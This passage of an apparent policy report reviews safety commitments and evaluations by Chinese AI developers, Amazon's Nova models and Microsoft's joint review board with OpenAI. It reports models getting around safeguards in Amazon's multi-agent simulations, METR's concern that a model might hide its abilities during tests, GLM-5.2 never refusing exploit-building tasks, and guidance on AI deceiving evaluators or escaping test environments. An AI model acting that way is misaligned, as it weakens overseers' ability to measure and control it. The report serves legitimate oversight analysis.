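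CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as its main rival in AI, which is a reason for some caution. But it also reported favorable results, and anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in its own evaluations.

CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because people who download the weights can remove the model's refusals.

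### MiniMax and 01.AI

Much less evidence is available for MiniMax. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* describes how Holistic AI, an AI governance company, red-teamed MiniMax's M2 model alongside models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Neither CAISI's assessment nor the comparison in Z.ai's GLM-5.3 card includes a MiniMax model. Testers may prefer to spend their time on the strongest open model.

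The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including MiniMax and Z.ai, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match only 31 of them (3.6%) to a published safety result, and nine of the models had a result by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

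The 3.6% figure understates disclosure for the most important models. Nine companies can't have released 857 flagships, so many of these models must be smaller or specialized versions that the Seoul commitments would not cover. But disclosure is hardly better for reasoning models, a more relevant group. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of them.

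When results appeared after a release, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Of the nine documents available at launch, only three covered cyberattacks or biological risks, and GLM-5.3's came closest to a proper assessment of the model's abilities in these areas. The companies may have done more testing in private. The Seoul text asks for an assessment before release, which a company could carry out without publishing every test result.

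01.AI may not have a frontier model to assess. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that the company would stop pursuing the largest models and concentrate on smaller ones and business applications. SemiAnalysis also left 01.AI off its list of nine leading developers. If the company has kept to that plan, its lack of a framework poses little danger. But it signed the Seoul commitments a month after Lee said this, so, like Samsung, it is still bound by its promise to publish one.

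### The rules in China

Chinese developers are subject to rules that are more binding than the Seoul commitments. They must register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public in China. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

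In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies added a requirement to set up AI ethics committees that review projects. The requirement applies to companies as well as universities and research institutes, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

China's national guidance increasingly covers severe AI risks. The standards committee TC260 publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework as guidance for the whole country, separate from the company frameworks promised in Seoul. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found more concern in the framework's 2025 version about misuse of open models and loss of control over AI. Version 3.0, from September 2026, covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from a test environment. Antipov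 points out that it sets no binding thresholds for the most capable models.

The companies have also made promises in China. Concordia AI's newsletter (2025) reported that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. The same alliance has since recruited companies for safety tests by CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

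CAICT's earlier tests show that outside checking happens in China. In July 2025 it released risk ratings for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk and four as lower risk. CAICT anonymized most of the reported results, so they are of little use for judging Zhipu.

### Can Chinese rules replace a framework?

Z.ai could argue that these rules already serve much of the purpose of a safety framework. A regulator that can keep a service off the market is a stronger check than a document the company writes, interprets and enforces itself. Most of the twelve published frameworks have weak provisions for outside oversight, and the companies can revise them at will. Regulators may also have seen test results that Z.ai has never published.

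The Future of Life Institute partly agrees, since it attributes Z.ai's safety rating largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. But it doesn't consider regulation sufficient, and it regards leaving everything to government guidance for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

The table sets Chinese rules against the four parts of a framework described in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

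| Part of a framework | What Chinese rules and guidance provide |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | National guidance covers severe risks such as loss of control, but does not require companies to test for them |
| Setting limits on risk | No binding thresholds for the most capable models |
| Safeguards | Rules mainly for content, applications and AI agents |
| Governance | Registration of services and ethics committees within companies |

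Chinese developers have no legal duty to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. The largest gap is the lack of binding thresholds, without which no test result would oblige them to add safeguards or stop.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT itself has observed that foreign safety tests concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A model could therefore do very well on the Chinese tests and still help with an attack on a browser.

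The publicly released version of GLM-5.2, for example, never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, whatever checks the model had passed in China. Rules for online services also have little effect on a model once someone abroad has downloaded it.

Beijing may close part of this gap by restricting AI exports. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. By October there were new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. Such controls could keep a dangerous model from foreign users, but they would not reveal how Z.ai decides that a model is dangerous.

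Obeying Chinese law can't fulfil the Seoul promise, because the signatories agreed to publish their frameworks. In a published framework, Z.ai could explain which tests Chinese regulators already require, add its own thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describe the procedure it followed for GLM-5.3.

### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same national rules as Z.ai but did not sign in Seoul, so comparing them with Z.ai is a rough test of whether signing made a difference. None of the three had published a framework by June 2026, so signing made no difference on the central promise. The Future of Life Institute also gave all three companies the same three recommendations, word for word.

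Z.ai looks somewhat more open, since it answered the institute's survey and the other two did not. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions and seemed harder to hijack than the other Chinese models, which came from DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither of which signed. Z.ai was also the first to publicly delay a release for safety.

But Alibaba's overall score from the institute was almost identical to Z.ai's (0.87 against 0.88), while DeepSeek scored 0.47. The institute praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendencies to act against their users' or developers' intentions. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, but neither has a public record comparable to Alibaba's.

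Z.ai may have signed because it was already open, rather than becoming open because it signed. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, at a time when it had little obvious need to join. Its staged release of GLM-5.3 came more than two years later and seems to have had a more immediate cause, the model's unusual skill at hacking. Moonshot, which never signed the Seoul commitments, had also limited its Kimi models' help with cyberattacks by October 2026, according to Concordia AI.

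## Amazon's safety tests of its Nova models

Unlike Cohere, Mistral and the Korean, Gulf and Chinese signatories, Amazon has published detailed results from testing its own models against the thresholds in its safety framework. The tests improved a lot between 2025 and 2026. In its first evaluation, of a model called Nova Premier, Amazon did not state what result would count as a failure in any of the three risk areas. In a later study, a model exceeded Amazon's criteria for one type of weapon, and Amazon added safeguards and tested it again.

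### Three thresholds and two rounds of tests

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework at the Paris summit in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. In the framework, Amazon sets one capability threshold for each of three risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** A model crosses the threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives "material uplift" beyond public research and tools, and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
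- **Offensive cyber operations.** The model would have to give a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, enough extra help to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- **Automated AI research.** The model would have to take over entirely from human researchers in creating and releasing frontier models that pose severe risks.

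Before releasing each frontier model, Amazon runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limit of what the model can do. If the model reaches a capability threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a "safeguards evaluation" to check that they work. The order matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and a user may find a way around the refusal.

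The safeguards are of two kinds. Safety measures, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, are meant to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability. Security measures are meant to keep anyone from stealing the weights or disabling the filters. If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has better ones.

The testing team must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice president in charge of its development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make a "go/no-go decision" without needing any outsider's agreement. The promise covers only deployment, so Amazon could keep developing a model that it considered too dangerous to release.

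*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon's framework 18%, the median score. Amazon doesn't define "frontier model" in the framework, but has treated Nova Premier and most of the Nova 2 family as covered by it.

### Nova Premier's scores

Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on 30 April 2025. In the model card, Amazon (2025) named the tests it had run and concluded that the model was below all three thresholds, but gave no scores for these tests. On 7 July, Amazon's responsible AI team published the detailed results in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) and judged the model safe for public release.

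The table compares Nova Premier with the older Nova Pro and the newer Nova 2 Lite. The virology and Cybench figures come from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), a later report by the same team.

| Test | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP, biology | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
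| WMDP, chemistry | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the fix for an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Find and correct such errors in free text | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve problems in virology laboratory work | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | Solve 40 hacking exercises | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
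| Cybench, guided | The same exercises with step-by-step help | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

For these safety tests, Amazon made direct comparisons only with its own earlier models. It described the WMDP results as typical of frontier models, which generally score between 40% and 90%, a range too wide to be informative. In the model card, it had compared Nova Premier with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but only on general abilities. Nova Premier trailed both on most of these, including graduate-level science questions (57% against 68% and 71%). Amazon didn't use these results to argue that Nova Premier added little to the risk from models people could already use, though they supported that argument reasonably well.

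### Biology: 44 answers the model should not have given

A low score on a benchmark of this kind can show that a model is below the threshold, since a model that knows little biology can't teach much of it. But the threshold depends on how much the model helps a person compared with other sources, so the benchmark can't show that a model scoring 84% is below it.

The virology result deserves more weight than Amazon gave it. In the January 2026 report, Amazon noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on this test, even with internet access. Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite both scored higher, but Amazon compared their scores only with each other and with Nova Pro's. A good score is relevant to whether a model can provide expert-level instruction, the first element of the threshold, though it doesn't show that the model can help a novice build a weapon.

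Nemesys Insights, a firm whose specialists study weapons and terrorism, ran Amazon's main human test of Nova Premier. It selected 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts then blind-scored each of the model's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety.

Nova Premier refused 17% of the 120 prompts outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 "Definitely Should Not Respond". Amazon reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that about 72 of the 120 prompts were in that category. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

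Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. That may well be right, since incomplete answers would leave a novice with gaps. But Amazon had not stated what result would have been sufficient, and it is hard to know what would have counted as a failure if accurate answers to most of the prompts that experts wanted refused did not.

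The study also could not measure uplift, because Nemesys did not compare people working with and without the model. Amazon referred to "uplift studies" with Nemesys in the model card, but its researchers later classified this study as expert scoring.

The tests covered the other weapons less thoroughly. According to the model card, Nemesys explored threats to nuclear facilities, the Gomes Group looked at whether chemical synonyms could get past the safeguards, and Deloitte tested knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Amazon published no results from this work, so the public evidence for its conclusion about all four types of weapon is mostly about biology.

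### Hacking tests with the filters on

Nova Premier solved one of the 40 Cybench exercises without guidance and three with it, the same as Nova Pro. Amazon took this as evidence that the model's better knowledge of security had not made it better at real attacks.

The low score is less reassuring because Amazon did not test the model at full ability. In one exercise, content filters blocked Nova Premier before it produced the final attack code. Amazon also thought the model probably failed to finish several cryptography exercises because of its safety training, not because it lacked knowledge. If so, the score partly measures the safeguards, which the framework leaves to the second round of tests.

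Amazon's internal security teams ran the manual tests. They tried to get the model to write malware that would escape detection, and asked it to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source programs that developers had fixed in later versions. The second task is close to the threshold, which covers discovering new vulnerabilities. But Amazon did not report how many flaws the model found. It reported that the model had "capable guardrails", which is again a finding about safeguards.

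Nova Premier was probably below the cyber threshold. Its general coding scores were modest, and a model that needs help with easy exercises is unlikely to automate sophisticated attacks. But a test with the filters off would have established this more firmly than the evidence Amazon published.

### A very high threshold for AI research

Amazon's case is strongest on automated AI research. The company used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, and described three attempts. In one, Nova Premier had to repair a model with a corrupted component. It worked out much of the model's structure but submitted a version that crashed.

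METR reviewed full transcripts of six tasks and rescored the model's submissions by hand. Every submission either did not work or did materially worse than the reference solution. METR concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning probably would not change this.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed on research tasks. Other models flagged unsafe behavior, such as getting around safeguards, in 56% of the scenarios, up from 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon attributed the increase to Nova Premier's capacity for more complex interactions and decided on review that the model had not crossed any threshold. The flags are a reason to look at the model's conduct, but they are weak evidence of whether it could replace a researcher.

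No model of that generation could plausibly have failed this part of the evaluation, because the threshold requires full automation of research. A model that did 90% of a frontier laboratory's research would still fall below it. The passing result is believable, but the threshold gives little early warning.

### What the outside evaluators did

Amazon calls Nemesys and METR "independent auditors" and writes that outside reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. But Nemesys's reported findings covered only biological weapons, and METR's covered only AI research. Amazon mentions no outside review of the cyber results.

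METR also noticed that filters were active during the simulations. It recommended repeating some tests with the safeguards off, to rule out that the model was hiding its abilities.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free access that they provide. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Amazon doesn't disclose whether or how much it paid Nemesys. METR had also commented on a draft of the framework, and Nemesys specialists later wrote a paper with Amazon's staff on testing methods. Neither fact discredits their findings, but the word "auditor" suggests more distance from Amazon than METR and Nemesys had.

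Amazon's answers to the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire add little. Amazon said it uses independent outside expertise to assess risks "where appropriate", then listed activities such as working with governments and rewarding security researchers, largely in the words of its framework. The Nova Premier evaluation is much more informative about what outsiders did.

### Whether Amazon published on time

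The detailed evaluation came out 68 days after Nova Premier's release, but the delay did not breach Amazon's commitment. Amazon had promised to test its models before deployment and to publish "information about the frontier model evaluation" in connection with each launch, for example in a model card. The April model card named the tests and gave the conclusions, which is enough to satisfy such loose wording.

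The delay still mattered because a customer who read the card in April would have learned that the model posed no "elevated security risk", but not that it had answered 44 prompts experts thought it should definitely refuse.

Amazon followed the same pattern with Nova 2, which it announced on 2 December 2025. Nova 2 Lite was generally available at once, while Pro and Omni were previews, according to *Nova (Amazon)* on systems-analysis.ru.

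| Model | Launch | Published results under the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | Conclusions at launch, detailed report 68 days later |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | Conclusions at launch, detailed report 56 days later |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2 December 2025, preview | Conclusions at launch |
| Nova 2 Omni | 2 December 2025, preview | Conclusions at launch, from less detailed testing |
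| Nova 2 Sonic (speech) | 2 December 2025 | None in the model card |

### Nova 2 Lite and radiological weapons

Amazon wrote in the Nova 2 model card that "current evaluations" with Nemesys put the models below the weapons threshold and that assessments were continuing. The final result appeared in the January report. In an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

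Amazon did not say whether it made these changes before or after the December launch. If it made them afterwards, customers had access for some weeks to a model that lacked safeguards Amazon later decided it needed. The framework allows repeated testing, but it is meant to find such problems before release.

Amazon also reported that Nova 2 Lite was below the "overall" weapons threshold. Its framework doesn't use the word "overall" and defines the threshold as enabling a non-expert to produce and deploy "a CBRN weapon". A radiological weapon meets that description, so good results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons can't offset a bad radiological result. Uplift alone would not cross the threshold, because the model must also make success reliable, but the January report has no figures on reliability.

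The other tests of Nova 2 Lite were more realistic than those of Nova Premier. Amazon's testers connected the model to practice networks built for security training and let it work alone, then with extra context, then with a human. They found only a marginal improvement over the human baseline, in cloud security. On AI research, METR provided a statement in its own words. It did not run the tests itself and based its conclusion mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, along with information that helped rule out severe under-testing.

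### A test that a model could fail

In July 2026, Amazon and Nemesys published the kind of study that was missing in 2025. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set criteria in advance and tested an unreleased model with 527 participants. For most weapon types, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

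Each participant played an attacker with a fixed budget and planned an attack on paper. One group had only a search engine. A second had the model from the start. A third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This let the researchers distinguish the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

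An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. The researchers also checked whether experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in at least 10% of cases, and whether the plans were likely enough to succeed.

| Weapon type | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Limit for that chance |
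| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (acquiring and smuggling material) | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The model exceeded every criterion for radiological weapons, which under the study's rule means that it provided uplift. As the framework calls for, Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem, updated its filters and repeated the test. In the second test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

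The researchers based some of the limits on how often real plots had led to an attack, so the limit for chemical weapons is almost eight times the one for radiological weapons. An 11% chance of delivery is within the chemical limit but would exceed the radiological one. It isn't obvious why a model should be allowed to help more with the type of attack that has succeeded more often. The choice of limits did not decide the chemical result, though, because the model also did not show material uplift for chemical weapons.

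The study has two other limits. Nobody did laboratory work, so the chances of success are expert guesses. The participants also had only hours to plan, while a real attacker might have months.

Gupta and colleagues don't name the model. It may be Nova 2 Lite, since both studies found a problem only with radiological weapons, but they had different numbers of participants. If so, their statement that Amazon added safeguards "prior to broader deployment" would partly answer the question about the December launch.

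### Ergo and the unrevised framework

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year. No revised version is easy to find, and Gupta and colleagues still cited the 2025 text in July 2026. Amazon may have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged, which would keep the promise without producing a public record.

*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of the Nova family, including Premier and Omni, to concentrate on one new frontier model. On 2 December 2026 Amazon unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and professional work, according to *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (Reuters, 2026). *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026) reported that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and that, in Amazon's results, it beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on two tests of software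 and automation work.

Ergo is harder for the framework to handle than any Nova model because its weights are open. Amazon dealt with the radiological problem partly through filters and monitoring, which anyone running the weights themselves can leave out. Security measures against theft are also irrelevant once Amazon has released the weights. The maximal capability evaluation therefore matters most for an open model, and it should include fine-tuning to remove refusals. If Amazon takes as long as it did with Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, it would publish a detailed report in late January or early February 2027.

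### Models that Amazon only hosts

Amazon also distributes other companies' models through its cloud service Bedrock, and is one of the main companies to do so. The framework covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon", so it does not require Amazon to test a model from Anthropic or OpenAI before offering it to customers, even if that model is far more capable than Nova.

The difference is largest in cybersecurity. Amazon announced that Bedrock would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at the same conference where it launched Ergo (クラウド Watch, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026). Amazon tested Nova 2 Lite, which solved four of 40 hacking exercises unaided, against its cyber threshold. It does not have to test GPT-6 Cyber that way, although OpenAI sells that model for security work.

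This division is sensible because the developer knows its model best, can test it without safeguards and can retrain it, and OpenAI has its own framework. Amazon also has teams that look for abuse across its cloud, whichever model a customer uses. But the Seoul signatories promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose severe risks they could not adequately limit, and offering a model to customers is arguably a way of deploying it. Amazon could close the gap by requiring developers to show it their own evaluation before a frontier model appears on Bedrock, which its framework does not do.

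## Microsoft's joint release reviews with OpenAI

Amazon's framework does not cover models that Amazon only hosts. Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, and in 2021, years before Amazon's framework, it set up the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review the most capable models before release.

According to a former OpenAI employee and later press investigations, Microsoft bypassed the board in late 2022 by giving users in India a version of Bing that contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Few allegations about the less-watched signatories are as specific. The alleged breach was of an internal rule, because Microsoft had not yet made any of its promises in Washington or Seoul.

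### How a review worked

In October 2023 Microsoft (2023) described the board to the UK government in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, the same document that later earned it points from Wang and colleagues for protecting model weights. It described a process with four main parts:

1. Microsoft and OpenAI together define capability thresholds. A model that reaches one needs a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include Microsoft putting the model into a product such as Bing.
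2. Staff write up the risks they have found, how they measured them and what they did about them. They include adversarial tests and outside evaluations "as appropriate".
3. The board reviews the model. Part of the review is finding out what the model can do.
4. Microsoft then reviews the finished product by itself. At this stage it can add safeguards, such as content filters, and measure whether they work.

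Reaching one of the joint board's thresholds only required a review, whereas the thresholds companies later agreed to set in Seoul call for safeguards or a halt.

Microsoft's description of the board omits its thresholds, its members and how they voted. Microsoft also didn't explain whether either company could veto a release, or whether a small public test counted as a deployment. It did name the chairs of its own Responsible AI Council, who were its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

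Models do seem to have needed approval before they were given to users. In 2024 a Microsoft spokesman defended the company's first release of GPT-4 technology by saying that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it.

There is little evidence about how strict the reviews were. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, said that safety procedures such as the joint board rarely seemed to slow anything down. Lopatto (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a deposition that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She may not have meant the joint board.

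### The test in India

The test became public within a few months. By late November 2022, people in India were describing problems with Bing's new chatbot on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum. Their posts attracted wide attention only after Microsoft launched the chatbot more broadly in February 2023 and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine.

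The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then pointed out the earlier posts, and Futurism wrote that a Microsoft spokesperson "seemed to confirm" that testing had begun before the launch. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently used the chatbot months earlier. But no one could tell from users' posts which model Microsoft was running or whether the safety board had approved it.

Kokotajlo raised both questions in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald republished. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

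In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and saw internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes their account of the test. The table compares the accounts.

| Account | Did the test use GPT-4? | Had the board approved it? | Basis |
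| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Some OpenAI employees believed so | No | What others told him |
| Microsoft, June 2024 | No, nor any other OpenAI model | The question would not arise | A spokesman's statement |
| The New Yorker, April 2026, as summarized by Madhyamam | Yes | No, and OpenAI had advised against the test | Interviews and internal documents |

The accounts also differ on who was to blame. According to Madhyamam's summary of The New Yorker, Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Kokotajlo also blamed the board, half of a joint arrangement with OpenAI, for failing to act afterwards. Windows Central, summarizing another press report, wrote that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had not shared information about the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the report's allegations.

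Some reporting supports the claim that OpenAI urged caution. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it put an early model into Bing. That warning may have been about the main launch, though, and not the test in India.

### Sworn testimony about skipped reviews

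In May 2026, former OpenAI insiders testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. The most relevant testimony, from former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, concerned OpenAI's conduct rather than Microsoft's test.

Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati said no.

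Murati may have been talking about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed in court that Altman had released that model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. When Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, Schizer replied that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

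The Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer gave his opinion assuming that Molo's facts were true. His answer therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. The same caution applies to a Business Insider article, reposted by Sarkari Forms, which reports that Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness about an unreviewed test of GPT-4.

The jury rejected Musk's suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but the verdict doesn't settle these questions either, because the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit structure. If Murati's account is accurate, OpenAI's leadership was also willing to bypass a safety review, which makes it more believable that the joint board had little power over Microsoft.

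### Microsoft's denial

In June 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later confirmed using GPT-4 in India. If so, Shaw's first claim was wrong, and so was the date in his second, since people in India were using GPT-4 in 2022. The main evidence that the board had not approved the test is Kokotajlo's second-hand account and The New Yorker's reporting, because Microsoft's confirmation doesn't show this by itself.

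Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" also seems inconsistent with Microsoft's statement to the UK government eight months earlier that it and OpenAI had established the joint board's processes in 2021. Perhaps the same process ran under another name at first. If so, the test needed the predecessor's approval, and Microsoft can't argue that no joint review existed in 2022.

Microsoft's denial seems to have made the allegation less newsworthy. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the India claim Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times article, noted the denial, and predicted that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed. That was a fair reading at the time, because the public evidence consisted of one second-hand account and a flat denial, and outsiders had no record of the board's decisions to check the account against.

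Microsoft may have made an honest mistake. Shaw may have relied on colleagues who didn't know which model had run in one country 18 months earlier. But any rule about reviewing models before release only works if the company knows which models it has released to the public and when.

### Which rule the test broke

If the reports are right, Microsoft broke its agreement with OpenAI to review models as capable as GPT-4 before deploying them. It did not break a public promise, because the test took place about eight months before Microsoft signed the White House commitments and 18 months before the Seoul summit.

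The White House commitments might not have prevented the test in India even if they had been in force. GPT-4 was probably more powerful than any model released by late 2022, so they would have covered it. But the companies promised to red-team such models, not to get a board's approval. Microsoft says it had done "extensive red teaming" of the model with OpenAI before Bing's limited preview. It is unclear whether enough of that work came before the test.

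The Seoul text would have been more useful, since it calls for a risk assessment before release and for companies to follow their own procedures. Microsoft (2023) had also gone beyond the White House text in a July 2023 list of additional commitments, which promised that experts independent of the product team would red-team high-risk systems before deployment. A product team that gave users a high-risk model before that testing would now be breaking Microsoft's public promise.

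No severe harm from the test is on record, and a chatbot that behaves strangely is far less dangerous than one that helps someone build a weapon. Skipping the review still mattered because the board was supposed to find out what a new model could do. Without it, Microsoft had less reason to be confident that strange answers were the worst users in India would encounter.

Microsoft also seems to have learned too little from the test. The problems users described in November resembled those that made headlines in February. According to Semafor, Brad Smith wrote around the launch that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms together. They may well have done so, but Microsoft still launched a chatbot with similar problems after more than two months of user complaints.

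### What Microsoft told the UK government

These reports change how Microsoft's October 2023 statement reads. Microsoft wrote that it had "exercised this review process" on several frontier models, and named only GPT-4 in that passage. It also took credit for setting up the board "well ahead of regulation or external commitments".

The sentence about GPT-4 may be literally true, since Shaw later said reviewers had approved the early 2023 release. But a government official reading it would naturally conclude that the board had approved GPT-4 before the public used it, which would be wrong if the reports about India are correct.

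Microsoft also offered Bing's chatbot as its detailed example of good practice. The example begins with red-teaming before "our limited release preview" and does not mention India. It lists gradual release, content filters and a cap on conversation length as safeguards. A small test in one country could have been a sensible first stage of a gradual release if the board had approved it beforehand.

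Microsoft (2023) dated the launch of the new Bing to February 2023 in its guide to the product's safety measures. That is correct for the official launch, but the first users had used the chatbot in 2022.

Whoever wrote the statement to the UK government may not have known about the test. Either way, the omission shows that a company's description of its own procedures, the kind of evidence Wang and colleagues relied on, can leave out a lapse.

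### Reviews after the 2025 restructuring

The two companies' relationship has changed a lot since they set up the board. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its oversight role.

OpenAI also announced its own safety and security committee in May 2024, shortly before Kokotajlo's allegations appeared. Two years later, Zico Kolter chaired the AI safety committee of the nonprofit's board. Courthouse News reports that he was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board, which gives him some distance from its commercial decisions.

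Under the process Microsoft described in 2023, a new OpenAI model would go first to the joint board and then to Microsoft's own product review. OpenAI's committee is another possible check. The product review matters most if the joint board has lapsed or lost influence, because it is the only one of these checks Microsoft can run without OpenAI. Microsoft has since written a safety framework under its Seoul commitments.

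All of these reviewers belong to organizations that benefit when OpenAI's models sell, including the nonprofit, whose stake in the for-profit company was worth an estimated $200 billion at the time of the trial. A joint board could still be useful, because one partner may notice a problem the other would prefer to ignore. According to The New Yorker, that is roughly what happened in 2022, when OpenAI advised against the test. But Microsoft already had access to GPT-4 and controlled Bing, so it could start the test without the board.

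Microsoft could make such a lapse much easier to spot by publishing the date the reviewers approved each OpenAI model it deploys and the date the first members of the public could use it.

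## Microsoft's framework and its own MAI models

Microsoft published its safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025 to meet its Seoul commitments. The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft builds itself, but the company's best-known AI products ran on OpenAI's models at the time.

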